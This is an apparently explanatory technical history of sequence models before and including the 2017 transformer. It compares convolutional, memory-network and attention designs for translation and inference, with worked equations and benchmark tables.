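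Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. In tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, it added and multiplied without error. An LSTM with attention got 73% of 25-bit additions completely right but no 100-bit ones, and it couldn't learn 20-bit multiplication at all. The Neural GPU's result was fragile, however. For each task, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks with different settings and random starting weights, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits. They could train that many partly because each network had only about 30,000 weights, compared with 384 million in Google's 2014 translation model. They ran no translation experiment but listed language processing as promising future work.

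Eleven months later, Kaiser tried the design on the WMT 2014 English-French task with Samy Bengio, also at Google Brain (not Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal laboratory). In *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, Kaiser and Bengio (2016) contrast attention, which reads from a fixed memory, with what they call active memory, where every part of the memory changes at every step. The original Neural GPU translated very poorly, with a BLEU score below 5.

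They traced the failure to the network choosing each output word independently of the others. This works for arithmetic, where each input has one right answer, but a sentence can have several correct translations. If a network gives equal probability to "merci beaucoup" and "mille mercis" as translations of "many thanks" and picks each word separately, it is as likely to produce "mille beaucoup" as either correct phrase.

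Kaiser and Bengio first modified the Neural GPU so that each output word depended on the one before it. This improved perplexity, but BLEU stayed below 5. They then added a decoder that updates its own grid once per output word and keeps a record of the words it has produced so far. They called this version the Extended Neural GPU.

| Model | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | 30.1 | below 5 |
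| Each word depends on the previous word | 11.8 | below 5 |
| Extended Neural GPU | 3.3 | 29.6 |
| GRU with attention | 3.4 | 26.4 |

The two models were similar in size, with about 110 million weights in the Extended Neural GPU and about 120 million in the attention model. The Extended Neural GPU lost less quality on long sentences. Its three-point lead in BLEU is less reliable than it looks, because the perplexities are nearly equal and the two models searched for translations differently. The attention model used a beam of 12. The Extended Neural GPU needed its output length set in advance, so Kaiser and Bengio ran it at every length from one to two times the source and kept the most probable result, which takes a lot of computation. Both models scored far below GNMT, Google's much larger recurrent system, which had reached about 39 on the same test a month earlier.

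Kaiser and Bengio's convolutional model was also no faster than the attention model. A training step took about 1.7 seconds, against 1.2 for the attention model, and the decoder was still recurrent, updating its grid one step after another. The experiment did show that a convolutional network could match attention on real translation if each output word depended on all the earlier ones. Recurrent decoders had worked that way since 2014. Kaiser and Bengio remark that researchers had rarely tried this with other kinds of network, which is some evidence for the view that ideas came slowly.

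They suggested that active memory might replace soft attention altogether, since they knew of no task where attention did clearly better. One of their arguments was that a softmax tends to put most of its weight on a single item. To add two numbers written one after the other, a network has to look up a digit in each, which is hard with a single attention mechanism. They noted that two attention heads, meaning two separate sets of weights, would solve the problem.

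### ByteNet: translation without attention

DeepMind's ByteNet came out in the same month and used no recurrence in either the encoder or the decoder. Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) described it in *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time*. ByteNet translates character by character, which avoids unknown words but makes every sequence several times longer. A sentence of 24 words has perhaps 140 characters, so attention between two such sentences would compute 140 × 140, or 19,600, scores, compared with 576 for words. This quadratic growth was their main objection to attention, and they designed ByteNet so that its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

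The encoder is a stack of dilated convolutions of width 3, and the decoder is a masked stack of the same kind on top of it. The dilations are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, repeated every five layers. Each set of five layers adds 62 positions, so the 30 layers in each half cover more than 370 characters, enough for most sentences.

To write character 50 of the German, the decoder uses the encoder's vector for position 50 of the English and the German written so far. It does not search for the relevant source word, so when German puts a verb at the end of a clause, the convolutions have to carry the information to the position where the decoder needs it. The encoder's output is as long as the source sentence, so the model does not have to compress the sentence into one fixed-length vector.

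The transformer paper gives ByteNet's English-German score as 23.75, the figure in the revised ByteNet paper. The first version, from October 2016, reported 18.9, which was below the 20.9 that the Stanford group had reached with a single recurrent model in 2015. At that point, convolution without attention looked like an interesting design that translated worse than the recurrent models. The revised score, which other researchers were quoting by May 2017, put ByteNet ahead of every other model working on characters or pieces of words in the revised paper's comparison except the word-piece version of GNMT, at 24.61.

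ByteNet's decoder did better on its own as a language model, predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. In the first version, it needed 1.33 bits per character, compared with 1.34 for the best recurrent network. The margin was tiny, but all the other models in the table were recurrent.

### A convolutional encoder with a recurrent decoder

Facebook's group was more cautious and made only the encoder convolutional, keeping an LSTM decoder with attention. Convolutional encoders had a poor record in translation. A 2013 model only re-ranked the output of another system, and the one that the Montreal group tried in 2014 did worse than its recurrent encoder. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, November 2016) points out that the Montreal group then added attention to the recurrent model but did not go back to the convolutional one.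 The Facebook paper tests a convolutional encoder with attention.

They also argued that convolutional encoders should be easier to train because every word goes through the same number of transformations. A recurrent encoder transforms the first word of a 30-word sentence thirty times and the last word once.

On a small German-English dataset, an encoder with one convolutional layer scored 29.9 BLEU, a two-directional LSTM scored 29.7, and a deeper convolutional encoder reached 30.4. On the English-French data, which has 12 million sentence pairs, the best convolutional encoder had 20 layers and scored 35.7. The same group's LSTM encoder scored 35.3, and a much deeper recurrent system from another group scored 35.9. The gaps are small, and the convolutional encoder matched the LSTM on every dataset tested.

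Two findings from the small dataset mattered later. The first was that the convolutional encoder needed position embeddings, learned vectors that mark whether a word is first, second, third and so on. Without them, the single-layer model's BLEU score fell from 29.9 to 20.1, while the score of the LSTM, which gets word order from reading words in sequence, did not change. The second was that the encoder needed two separate stacks of layers for attention, one to supply the vectors that the decoder scores and one to supply the vectors that it averages. Using a single stack for both lowered BLEU from 28.5 to 22.9. Gehring and colleagues thought that scoring needs wide context and averaging needs information close to the word itself.

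A six-layer convolutional encoder, whose outputs each covered 13 words, did about as well on longer English-German sentences as an LSTM that covered the whole sentence. It matched or beat the LSTM in five of ten groups of sentences with 15 words or more. The decoder's attention probably makes up for the narrow windows, because it can collect information from several places in the source.

In training, the convolutional model processed 6,400 words per second on one GPU, and the LSTM processed 4,300. But training took no less time overall, because the convolutional model needed a training method that converged more slowly. When translating on a CPU, it was about a third faster than an LSTM with equal embedding sizes, even though it did roughly 1.6 times as many FLOPs. This is probably because a convolutional layer can run as one large matrix multiplication, while an LSTM has to do many smaller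 ones.

### ConvS2S, part by part

Six months later the same four researchers, with Denis Yarats, made the decoder convolutional too. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the resulting model, ConvS2S. The encoder and decoder of their English-German model each had 15 layers, 13 of them with kernels of width 3.

**Gated linear units.** The convolution at each position produces twice as many numbers as it needs. The network splits them into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and outputs

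$$v([A\;B]) = A \odot \sigma(B)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes each entry of $B$ to between 0 and 1. If $A$ is (2, −1) and $B$ is (3, −3), the gates are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the output is (1.91, −0.05). The first number passes almost unchanged and the second nearly disappears. *Sockeye* (2017), a paper on a translation toolkit that includes this model, treats the unit as a gated form of the ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The gates do a job like those of an LSTM, but they depend only on the words in the window, so no position waits for another.

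**Position embeddings.** ConvS2S adds a position vector to each word vector in both the encoder and the decoder. Removing these vectors lowered the score much less than it had in the encoder paper. In a smaller test model, the score fell from 21.7 to 21.2 without either set, and the translations were still about the right length. Gehring and colleagues infer that the layers can learn relative position within their receptive fields.

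**Residual connections.** Each layer adds its input to its output:

$$h_i^l = v(\ldots) + h_i^{l-1}$$

The training signal can then travel back through the addition without passing through every non-linear function. In the encoder paper, quality had dropped sharply in deep stacks without these connections. ConvS2S also multiplies each sum by $\sqrt{0.5}$ to keep the numbers from growing from layer to layer. It scales down the training signal to the encoder, which would otherwise be too large because it comes from many attention mechanisms.

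**Attention in every decoder layer.** Each decoder layer compares its state for target word $i$, combined with the vector for the previous target word, with all the encoder's outputs $z_j$. It uses dot products and a softmax, much like the simplest Stanford score, to get weights $a_{ij}$. The context vector is

$$c_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(z_j + e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the original input vector for source word $j$, with its position. The network scores $z_j$, which describes a stretch of the sentence, but averages in some of the word itself, a cheaper answer to the need that had led to two stacks six months earlier. It then adds $c_i$ to the layer's output, and the next layer starts from there.

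This arrangement also removed a wait in the Stanford decoder, where input feeding meant that the attention for one word had to be finished before the next word could be processed. ConvS2S instead passes attention results up to the next layer. A window of width 3 in layer 5 covers the attention results that layer 4 added for the current word and the two before it. During training, a GPU can therefore compute all the attention scores in a layer together.

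With attention in all five decoder layers, the test model scored 21.63 BLEU. It scored 21.26 with attention in only the first layer and 20.24, the worst result, with attention in only the last. So most of the benefit came from having attention somewhere below the top layer, and the additional attention layers added three or four tenths of a point. They slowed training by 4%, from 3,772 words per second with one attention layer to 3,624 with five. This answered the ByteNet paper's objection that attention takes quadratic time, at least for sentences split into words or pieces of words, where the sequences are short.

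### The scores, checked against the original papers

On English-German, ConvS2S averaged 25.16 BLEU over three runs, against 24.61 for GNMT. On English-French it averaged 40.51, against 38.95 for GNMT trained in the same way and 39.92 for GNMT with an extra training stage that optimised BLEU more directly. The table compares the transformer paper's figures for the two convolutional models with those in the models' own papers.

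| Result | In Vaswani and colleagues | In the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| ByteNet, English-German | 23.75 | 23.75 (first version: 18.9) |
| ConvS2S, English-German | 25.16 | 25.16 |
| ConvS2S, English-French | 40.46 | 40.51 |
| ConvS2S, eight models combined, English-German | 26.36 | 26.43 |
| ConvS2S, eight models combined, English-French | 41.29 | 41.44 |

The single-model English-German figures match. The other three are slightly lower in the transformer paper, possibly because Vaswani and colleagues copied them from a different draft. None of the differences would change a ranking.

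ConvS2S's half-point lead over GNMT on English-German is unlikely to come from a lucky random start, since both scores are averages over several runs, but different groups produced them and split words differently. ConvS2S was also not the best single model on English-German. Google's mixture-of-experts model, which still used LSTMs, scored 26.03 in one run, while the best ConvS2S run scored 25.39. On English-French, ConvS2S led 40.70 to 40.56. Together, these results suggest that convolutional models had drawn level with the best recurrent ones.

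The clearer gain was speed. ConvS2S translated 6,003 sentences 9.3 times faster than GNMT's published result, on an older and weaker GPU, with a higher BLEU score. Training parallelised as intended, though a full English-German run still took 18.5 days on a single GPU.

The parts of ConvS2S were also quite new. The paper on residual connections dates from 2015, DeepMind's masked convolutions from 2016, and the gated linear unit from December 2016, in another Facebook paper with three of the same authors. A group starting to build ConvS2S in September 2014 could have used convolution and, within days, attention, but would have had to invent much of what made a deep stack of layers trainable.

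### What distance still cost

The English-French ConvS2S decoder had 12 layers of width 3, which gives a receptive field of 1 + 12 × 2 = 25 tokens. The first fourteen tokens of a translation therefore could not directly affect the fortieth. The model still set a record, so this limit evidently did little harm on news sentences, which average about 24 words. A larger receptive field would have required more layers or wider kernels. An ordinary convolution of width $k$ on vectors of size $c$ uses $k \cdot c^2$ weights, so a kernel of width 31 needs about ten times as many weights as one of width 3.

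Kaiser, Gomez and Chollet (2017), in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the number of weights that wide windows need by splitting the convolution into two steps, in a model they called SliceNet. One step combines neighbouring words separately for each of the $c$ numbers in a vector, and the other mixes the numbers within each word. A layer with a window of $k$ words then needs $k \cdot c + c^2$ weights. With $c$ = 1,000, widening the window from 3 to 31 raises this from 1.003 million to 1.031 million. In a ByteNet-like model, the change cut the total from 314 million weights to 196 million and raised the share of tokens predicted correctly from 62.4% to 63.9%. Widening the windows up to 31 and removing dilation raised that share to 64.4%. Their largest models used windows as wide as 63, so a single layer could span most sentences.

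SliceNet also had attention, but in both SliceNet and ConvS2S, attention only connected the translation to the source. Words within the source, or within the translation, still exchanged information only through convolutions, and nobody in this line of work had tried using attention for this too.

SliceNet appeared in June 2017, the same month as the transformer, and two of its three authors, Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, also co-wrote the transformer paper. Gomez was a University of Toronto student working at Google Brain. Kaiser had already worked on the Neural GPU and active memory. The transformer paper's note on contributions credits them with designing and building much of tensor2tensor, a software library that replaced the group's earlier code, greatly improved its results and sped up its research. The library also contains the SliceNet code, and SliceNet and the transformer use the same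 position signal, a pattern of sine and cosine waves.

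## Attention within a single sentence before the transformer

A few groups had already used attention to connect the words of one text to each other, as the transformer does in every layer. In papers that appeared between March 2015 and March 2017, they reported results on question answering, language modelling, sentiment and entailment, but not on translation.

### One sentence instead of two

Researchers now describe attention in terms of queries, keys and values. The query is the vector the network is gathering information for, the keys are the vectors it scores the query against, and the values are the vectors it averages, weighted by those scores.

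In Bahdanau and colleagues' model, the query is the decoder's state, which comes from the translation, and the annotation of each source word is both its key and its value. In self-attention, the query, keys and values all come from the same sentence.

*Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Cheng, Dong and Lapata, 2016) uses the sentence "The FBI is chasing a criminal on the run" as an example. An LSTM carries information from "FBI" to "run" through seven updates of its hidden state. With self-attention, the new vector for "run" can draw on both "FBI" and "criminal" in one step. One self-attention layer can connect words at any distance, whereas a stack of convolutions needs more layers the farther apart the words are.

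Self-attention has two drawbacks. It needs a score for every pair of words, as attention between two sentences does. A weighted average of vectors also does not depend on their order, so the designer has to supply word order in some other way. The advantage is that a layer can compute all positions at the same time if it uses only vectors from the layer below, though not every early design did this.

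### End-to-end memory networks, March 2015

Facebook's earlier Memory Networks picked the single best-matching stored sentence. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) instead used a softmax to weight all the stored sentences, which let them train the network from questions and answers alone.

The network turns each stored sentence $x_i$ into two vectors using two separate weight matrices. One vector, $m_i$, is for matching, and the other, $c_i$, is for output. It turns the question into a vector $u$ and computes

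$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u^\top m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i, \qquad u' = u + o$$

In today's terms, $u$ is the query, $m_i$ a key and $c_i$ a value. The updated $u'$ becomes the query for another round over the same memory. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call each round a hop. One test story includes "John took the milk there" and "John moved to the hallway", followed by the question "Where is the milk?" In the first two hops, the network put weights of 0.88 and 1.00 on the sentence about taking the milk. In the third, it put all its weight on the move to the hallway and answered correctly.

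On 20 artificial question-answering tasks with 1,000 training examples each, networks with one, two and three hops had average error rates of 25.8%, 15.6% and 13.3%. An LSTM had an error rate of 51.3%, and the older Memory Network, which was trained with the relevant sentences marked, had 6.7%. The same network sometimes failed badly depending on its random starting weights, so the group trained each one ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

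The language-modelling experiment came closer to self-attention. The network had to predict the next word from a memory of up to 200 previous words, one per entry. With seven hops it reached a perplexity of 111 on the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus of about a million words, compared with 115 for an LSTM. On a larger Wikipedia corpus it reached 147, compared with the LSTM's 154. These are small gains over baselines that another group had tuned, but the network had no recurrence over the text, only from hop to hop.

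This was still some way from self-attention, because the words in memory never attended to one another. The task had no question, so the first query was a constant vector with every entry set to 0.1, and each hop then updated it. To mark order, the network added a learned vector for each position in the memory, much as ConvS2S did two years later.

*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016) extended the split between matching and output by letting the designer build keys that resemble questions and values that resemble answers. A stored fact might have "capital of France" as its key and "Paris" as its value. This was a precursor of the transformer's separate keys and values, but the query still came from a question outside the stored text. That November, Gehring and colleagues also separated matching from output in translation, using two stacks in their convolutional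 encoder.

### An LSTM with attention over its own past, January 2016

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, contrasted attention *between* a decoder and an encoder with attention *within* one sequence, which they called intra-attention. They thought that an LSTM squeezes too much into one state and has no explicit way to relate one word to another. Their model keeps the hidden state $h_i$ and the memory cell $c_i$ of every earlier word. At word $t$, a small network like the one in Bahdanau's model scores each earlier word, using that word's hidden state, the current word and the average $\tilde h_{t-1}$ from the step before. A softmax turns the scores into weights $s_i^t$, and the model takes two averages under them:

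$$\tilde h_t = \sum_{i<t} s_i^t h_i, \qquad \tilde c_t = \sum_{i<t} s_i^t c_i$$

The LSTM then updates its gates and memory as usual, with $\tilde h_t$ and $\tilde c_t$ in place of the previous word's state and cell. The hidden states work roughly as keys and the memory cells as values, since the network scores the hidden states and also averages the memory cells.

The network is still fully recurrent. The scores for word $t$ depend on the hidden states of all the earlier words and on the previous average, so a 30-word sentence still takes 30 steps. The network also computes 435 scores for that sentence, which makes it slower than a plain LSTM. The group kept the recurrence because they wanted to improve the LSTM's memory while simulating a person reading from left to right, which a network that processed all the words at once would not have done.

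The attention layer improved on plain LSTMs in all three tasks. On the Penn Treebank, a one-layer model reached a perplexity of 108, compared with 115 for the LSTM, and a three-layer model reached 102, compared with 107 for the best deep LSTM variant. A two-layer model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for a two-layer LSTM, though a convolutional network had reached 88.6%. Most of the attention weight fell on recent words, which Cheng and colleagues thought reasonable because long-distance relations are fairly rare. They also described two ways to combine their unit with a decoder's attention to the source and named translation as a use, but they tested these combinations only on entailment.

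### Decomposable attention, June 2016

Five months later, Parikh, Täckström and two colleagues at Google (2016) dropped the LSTM in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. They worked on the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, which has 570,000 pairs of English sentences written by people. For each pair, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

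Most earlier models built an elaborate representation of each sentence with an LSTM or a convolutional network. Parikh and colleagues thought this was often unnecessary. In one of their examples, Bob is in his room but cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning outside. Matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to see that "Bob is awake" follows. Matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" shows that "It is sunny outside" contradicts the sentence.

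The model starts with a fixed, pretrained vector for each word, which it projects down to 200 numbers. Write $a_i$ for the words of one sentence and $b_j$ for those of the other. In the *attend* step, a small feed-forward network $F$, one that processes each word separately, transforms every vector, and the model takes dot products:

$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^\top F(b_j), \qquad \beta_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}\, b_j$$

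The vector $\beta_i$ is the part of the other sentence that best matches word $i$. The model calculates a matching vector $\alpha_j$ for each word of the second sentence in the same way. If "sleep" scores 0 against "Bob" and "is" and 3 against "awake", the weights are about 0.045, 0.045 and 0.91, so $\beta$ for "sleep" is mostly the vector for "awake". The network $F$ runs once per word, which leaves only a dot product to compute for each pair.

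In the *compare* step, a second feed-forward network $G$ receives each word together with its match and produces a comparison vector:

$$v_{1,i} = G([a_i; \beta_i]), \qquad v_{2,j} = G([b_j; \alpha_j])$$

In the *aggregate* step, the model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a final network $H$ chooses one of the three labels from the two sums:

$$\hat y = H\Big(\Big[\sum_i v_{1,i};\ \sum_j v_{2,j}\Big]\Big)$$

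Parikh and colleagues' model processes all the words of a sentence in parallel. The attention scores also take little computation when sentences are short. For two 30-word sentences and vectors of 200 numbers, the dot products take 180,000 multiplications (900 × 200), while passing one sentence through a single 200-by-200 weight matrix takes 1.2 million. Parikh and colleagues estimated that the total work grows in the same way as an LSTM's as long as the sentence has fewer words than the vectors have numbers. They presented the parallelism mainly as a way to get quick answers from a trained model, and they reported no timings.

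The table compares models on SNLI's 9,824 test pairs. The parameter counts leave out the word vectors.

| Model | Recurrent | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LSTM encoders, no attention | yes | 3.0 million | 80.6% |
| LSTM with attention between sentences | yes | 252,000 | 83.5% |
| Matching LSTM | yes | 1.9 million | 86.1% |
| LSTM with intra-attention (Cheng and colleagues) | yes | 3.4 million | 86.3% |
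| Decomposable attention | no | 382,000 | 86.3% |
| Decomposable attention with intra-sentence attention | no | 582,000 | 86.8% |

Decomposable attention matched the best LSTM with about a ninth of the parameters. Cheng and colleagues had warned that their model was much larger than its rivals. At a similar size, with 330,000 parameters, their model scored 84.5%.

The last row adds an optional step in which each sentence first attends to itself:

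$$a'_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(f_{ij} + d_{i-j})}{\sum_k \exp(f_{ik} + d_{i-k})}\, a_j, \qquad f_{ij} = F_{\text{intra}}(a_i)^\top F_{\text{intra}}(a_j)$$

The model attaches $a'_i$ to the original vector $a_i$ before the attend step. In "he cannot sleep", the vector for "sleep" can then include information from "cannot", whereas the plain model compares the two words separately. The learned number $d_{i-j}$ depends only on how far apart two words are, and all distances of more than ten words share one value. This number is the model's only information about word order. The whole step uses self-attention without recurrence and can run in parallel, and it appeared twelve months before the transformer.

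### From entailment to translation

The intra-sentence step added half a percentage point to accuracy, or about 49 of the 9,824 test pairs. This was enough to beat all previously published results, but the step could easily be seen as a refinement. *Automatic Prediction of Discourse Connectives* (2017), which used decomposable attention to predict linking words such as "however", left it out because its reported benefit was small. The strongest evidence in Parikh and colleagues' paper was for attention between two sentences, which translation models already had. The paper's evidence that attention could also replace the recurrent layers that build up the meaning of each sentence was limited to the half-point gain from a single layer.

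A model also needs little knowledge of word order to do well on SNLI. The plain model adds up its comparison vectors, so shuffling the words of both sentences doesn't change its answer, yet it tied for the best published score. Parikh and colleagues give examples of the errors this can cause. In one, the first sentence is "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain" and the second is "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog." Both versions of decomposable attention answered that the second follows from the first, while two older models that used word order correctly found a contradiction. A translation system that confused who pulls whom would make an obvious error.

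The output is also very different. An entailment model chooses one of three labels, whereas a translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and each choice has to fit the earlier ones. Kaiser and Bengio attributed the Neural GPU's failure at translation to this problem that October. Decomposable attention had no decoder, so to generate sentences with it, someone would have had to design self-attention that covers only the words written so far and test whether it could keep a long translation grammatical.

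Researchers also didn't know whether attention within a sentence would work on longer sentences or in deeper networks. The first sentences in the nine examples that Parikh and colleagues print have 6 to 13 words, while English sentences in the WMT 2014 French test average about 24. Their model has one round of attention between the sentences and at most one within each, so its results were no evidence about deep stacks of attention layers. In mid-2016, a researcher could reasonably have guessed either way about whether a deep self-attention network would work for translation. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four Google researchers, later co-wrote the transformer paper. In August 2017, Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, reported that a model based on self-attention outperformed both recurrent and convolutional models on translation.

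### Self-attentive sentence embeddings, March 2017

The term "self-attention" also covered a simpler operation, which condenses a sentence into a fixed number of vectors. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, ran a two-directional LSTM over a sentence and collected its hidden states as the rows of a matrix $H$. They then computed

$$A = \text{softmax}\big(W_{2} \tanh(W_{1} H^\top)\big), \qquad M = A H$$

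Each row of $A$ is a set of weights over the words, and each row of $M$ is the matching weighted average. With 30 rows, the network could use different rows for different parts of the sentence. A training penalty discouraged the rows from focusing on the same words, and it raised accuracy on a set of Yelp restaurant and shop reviews from 61.7% to 64.2%. The transformer's multi-head attention later also used several sets of weights side by side.

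The queries in Lin and colleagues' method are the rows of $W_2$, which are the same for every sentence, so no word attends to another word. *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) distinguishes self-attention networks, which represent each word as a weighted sum of all the words, from self-attention pooling, which represents the whole sentence. Lin and colleagues' method is a form of pooling. They draw a similar contrast with Cheng and colleagues' attention, which they describe as more fine-grained because it relates individual words. They describe their own as needing less computation on long sentences because it runs only once.

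Lin and colleagues' model scored 84.4% on SNLI, just behind the 84.6% of the best model that reads each sentence separately. It also beat an LSTM and a convolutional network with ordinary pooling at classifying Yelp reviews and predicting the age of Twitter users. But it trailed decomposable attention on SNLI by two points, and it had 95 million parameters, most of them in one large layer after the attention. Lin and colleagues suggested that attention lets the LSTM concentrate on short-range context, because the final vectors no longer depend on what it carries to the end of the sentence. Three months before the transformer, their group, which included Yoshua Bengio, from the laboratory where attention in translation began, still treated attention as a supplement to recurrence.

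### The claim that it all began in 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published the LSTM with Hochreiter in 1997, dates the idea to March 1991, when he was at the Technical University of Munich and described a system in which one network changes the weights of another while both are running. In a June 2026 essay, summarised by akmaier in *Five Months in Munich*, he calls this system the first kind of transformer, 26 years before the paper by Vaswani and colleagues.

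Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, give the mathematical case. In the 1991 design a "slow" network turns each input $x^{(i)}$ into two vectors, $a^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$. Their outer product, a matrix holding every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second, goes into a matrix of "fast" weights, which then acts on the input:

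$$W^{(i)} = \sigma\big(W^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} \otimes b^{(i)}\big), \qquad y^{(i)} = W^{(i)} x^{(i)}$$

Now take self-attention with dot-product scores and delete the softmax. The output for a query $q$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its raw score, and the terms can be regrouped:

$$y = \sum_j v_j\,(k_j^\top q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j \otimes k_j\Big)\, q = W q$$

A small example shows that the two sides agree. Let the keys be (1, 0) and (0, 1), the values (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the query (1, 2). The scores are 1 and 2, so attention without the softmax gives 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (2, 7). The two outer products add up to a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and multiplying that matrix by the query also gives (2, 7). The network can therefore store one matrix of fixed size, updated word by word, instead of the individual keys and values. If $\sigma$ does nothing, this is the 1991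 update rule, with $v$ and $k$ in place of $a$ and $b$, but the 1991 system multiplied the matrix by the input itself, without a separate query.

The softmax prevents this regrouping because each weight depends on the query and all the keys together. In the example, it gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and an output of about (0.54, 2.46). Without the regrouping, a transformer has to keep every key and value, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Schlag and colleagues state their equivalence for "linear" transformers, later variants that replace the softmax with a function that can be regrouped, and add that it holds apart from normalisation.

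They also measured how much the softmax helps. A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of associations before they interfere with each other. With keys of 64 numbers, linear attention began making errors at about 60 stored pairs, while the softmax version had trouble only above 500. On WMT 2014 English-German, a standard transformer scored 27.7 BLEU and a linear one 26.8, under identical training settings. The gap was wider in language modelling, where the small standard model had a perplexity of 34.1 and the small linear model 38.3. Changing the update rule so that the network could overwrite old associations reduced the linear model's perplexity to 35.5.

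akmaier, in a newsletter post written with AI assistance, accepts the equivalence but replies that Vaswani and colleagues did something different. They combined scaled dot-product attention with several heads, position information, normalisation and a training recipe, in a form that suited the hardware and worked on real text. The post adds that computing in 1991 was so expensive that many experiments that now seem natural were out of reach.

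The translation scores support this reply except on the softmax. The linear model scored 26.8, above the 25.16 that ConvS2S averaged in 2017, although Schlag and colleagues trained it on newer GPUs and the two groups may have scored their output differently. A network using something close to the 1991 formula can therefore translate well when it also has the transformer's other parts, millions of sentence pairs and modern chips. Schmidhuber has a strong claim to the formula but a much weaker one to the transformer. The connection was also in print before June 2017, since Schlag and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Ba and others with relating a 1993 version of fast weights to Bahdanau's attention.

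## The transformer of June 2017: design and results

On 12 June 2017, Vaswani and colleagues posted the design of the transformer, a deep network built on self-attention that generates whole sentences. It keeps the encoder-decoder layout of 2014, and its decoder still attends to the source sentence. In both the encoder and decoder, self-attention replaces the LSTMs or convolutions of earlier models, so during training a GPU can process all the words of a sentence in parallel in every layer.

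"Attention Is All You Need" presents two sizes of the transformer, a base model with 65 million weights and a big one with 213 million. The numbers that follow are for the base model on English-German translation.

### Word vectors and positions

The model uses one vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, for both English and German. Each token has a learned vector of 512 numbers, and every layer takes in and returns 512 numbers per token, so a 30-token sentence is a 30-by-512 table throughout the network. The model multiplies the decoder's final vector by the same matrix of token vectors to get a score for each token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Using one matrix for the source, the translation and the output, instead of three, saves about 38 million weights.

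Self-attention ignores word order, so the model adds a position vector to each token vector before the first layer. ConvS2S learned its position vectors during training. The transformer uses fixed ones made of sine and cosine waves:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

Here $pos$ is the token's place in the sentence and $i$ numbers the 256 pairs of entries. The first pair is $(\sin pos, \cos pos)$, which is (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. It repeats about every six positions. The last pair barely changes over a sentence and repeats only after about 60,000 positions. Like the hands of a clock, the fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions and the slow pairs mark the rough location.

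Vaswani and colleagues chose waves because of what happens when a position shifts. If a pair has frequency $\omega$, then

$$\sin(\omega(pos+k)) = \cos(\omega k)\,\sin(\omega\, pos) + \sin(\omega k)\,\cos(\omega\, pos)$$

and the cosine follows a similar rule. The multipliers depend on the offset $k$ and not on $pos$, so a single matrix turns the vector for any position into the vector for the position $k$ places later. They hoped this would make it easy to learn rules such as "attend to the previous word". They also thought that waves might work on sentences longer than any in the training data, but reported no test of this.

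### Scaled dot-product attention

In the encoder, let $X$ be the table of vectors entering a layer, with one row per token. Three learned matrices turn it into queries, keys and values:

$$Q = XW^Q, \qquad K = XW^K, \qquad V = XW^V$$

In Bahdanau's model, one annotation served as both key and value. With separate matrices, training can settle independently what a word is matched on and what it contributes once it has been matched. The layer then computes

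$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key.

For "the black cat", $Q$ and $K$ have three rows each, and $QK^\top$ is a 3-by-3 table of dot products. The entry in row 3, column 2 is the dot product of the query for "cat" and the key for "black". The model divides every entry by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and applies the softmax to each row, so each row's weights add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ gives each word a weighted average of the three value vectors. None of these new vectors depends on another, so the model computes all three at once.

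Apart from the division, this is the "dot" score that Luong and colleagues tried at Stanford in 2015. Vaswani and colleagues preferred it to Bahdanau's small scoring network because it runs on highly optimised matrix-multiplication code, so it is much faster and uses less memory.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the spread of the dot products from growing with the length of the vectors, $d_k$. Suppose that the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of one entry from each then also has mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product is the sum of $d_k$ such products, and the variances of independent numbers add, so its variance is $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, the standard deviation is 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to 1.

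To see why this matters, suppose that the query for "cat" gets a score one standard deviation above average against one key, an average score against another and a score one standard deviation below average against the third:

| Key | Raw score | Weight without division | Score after division | Weight after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 8 | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.665 |
| cat | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.245 |
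| the | −8 | 0.0000001 | −1 | 0.090 |

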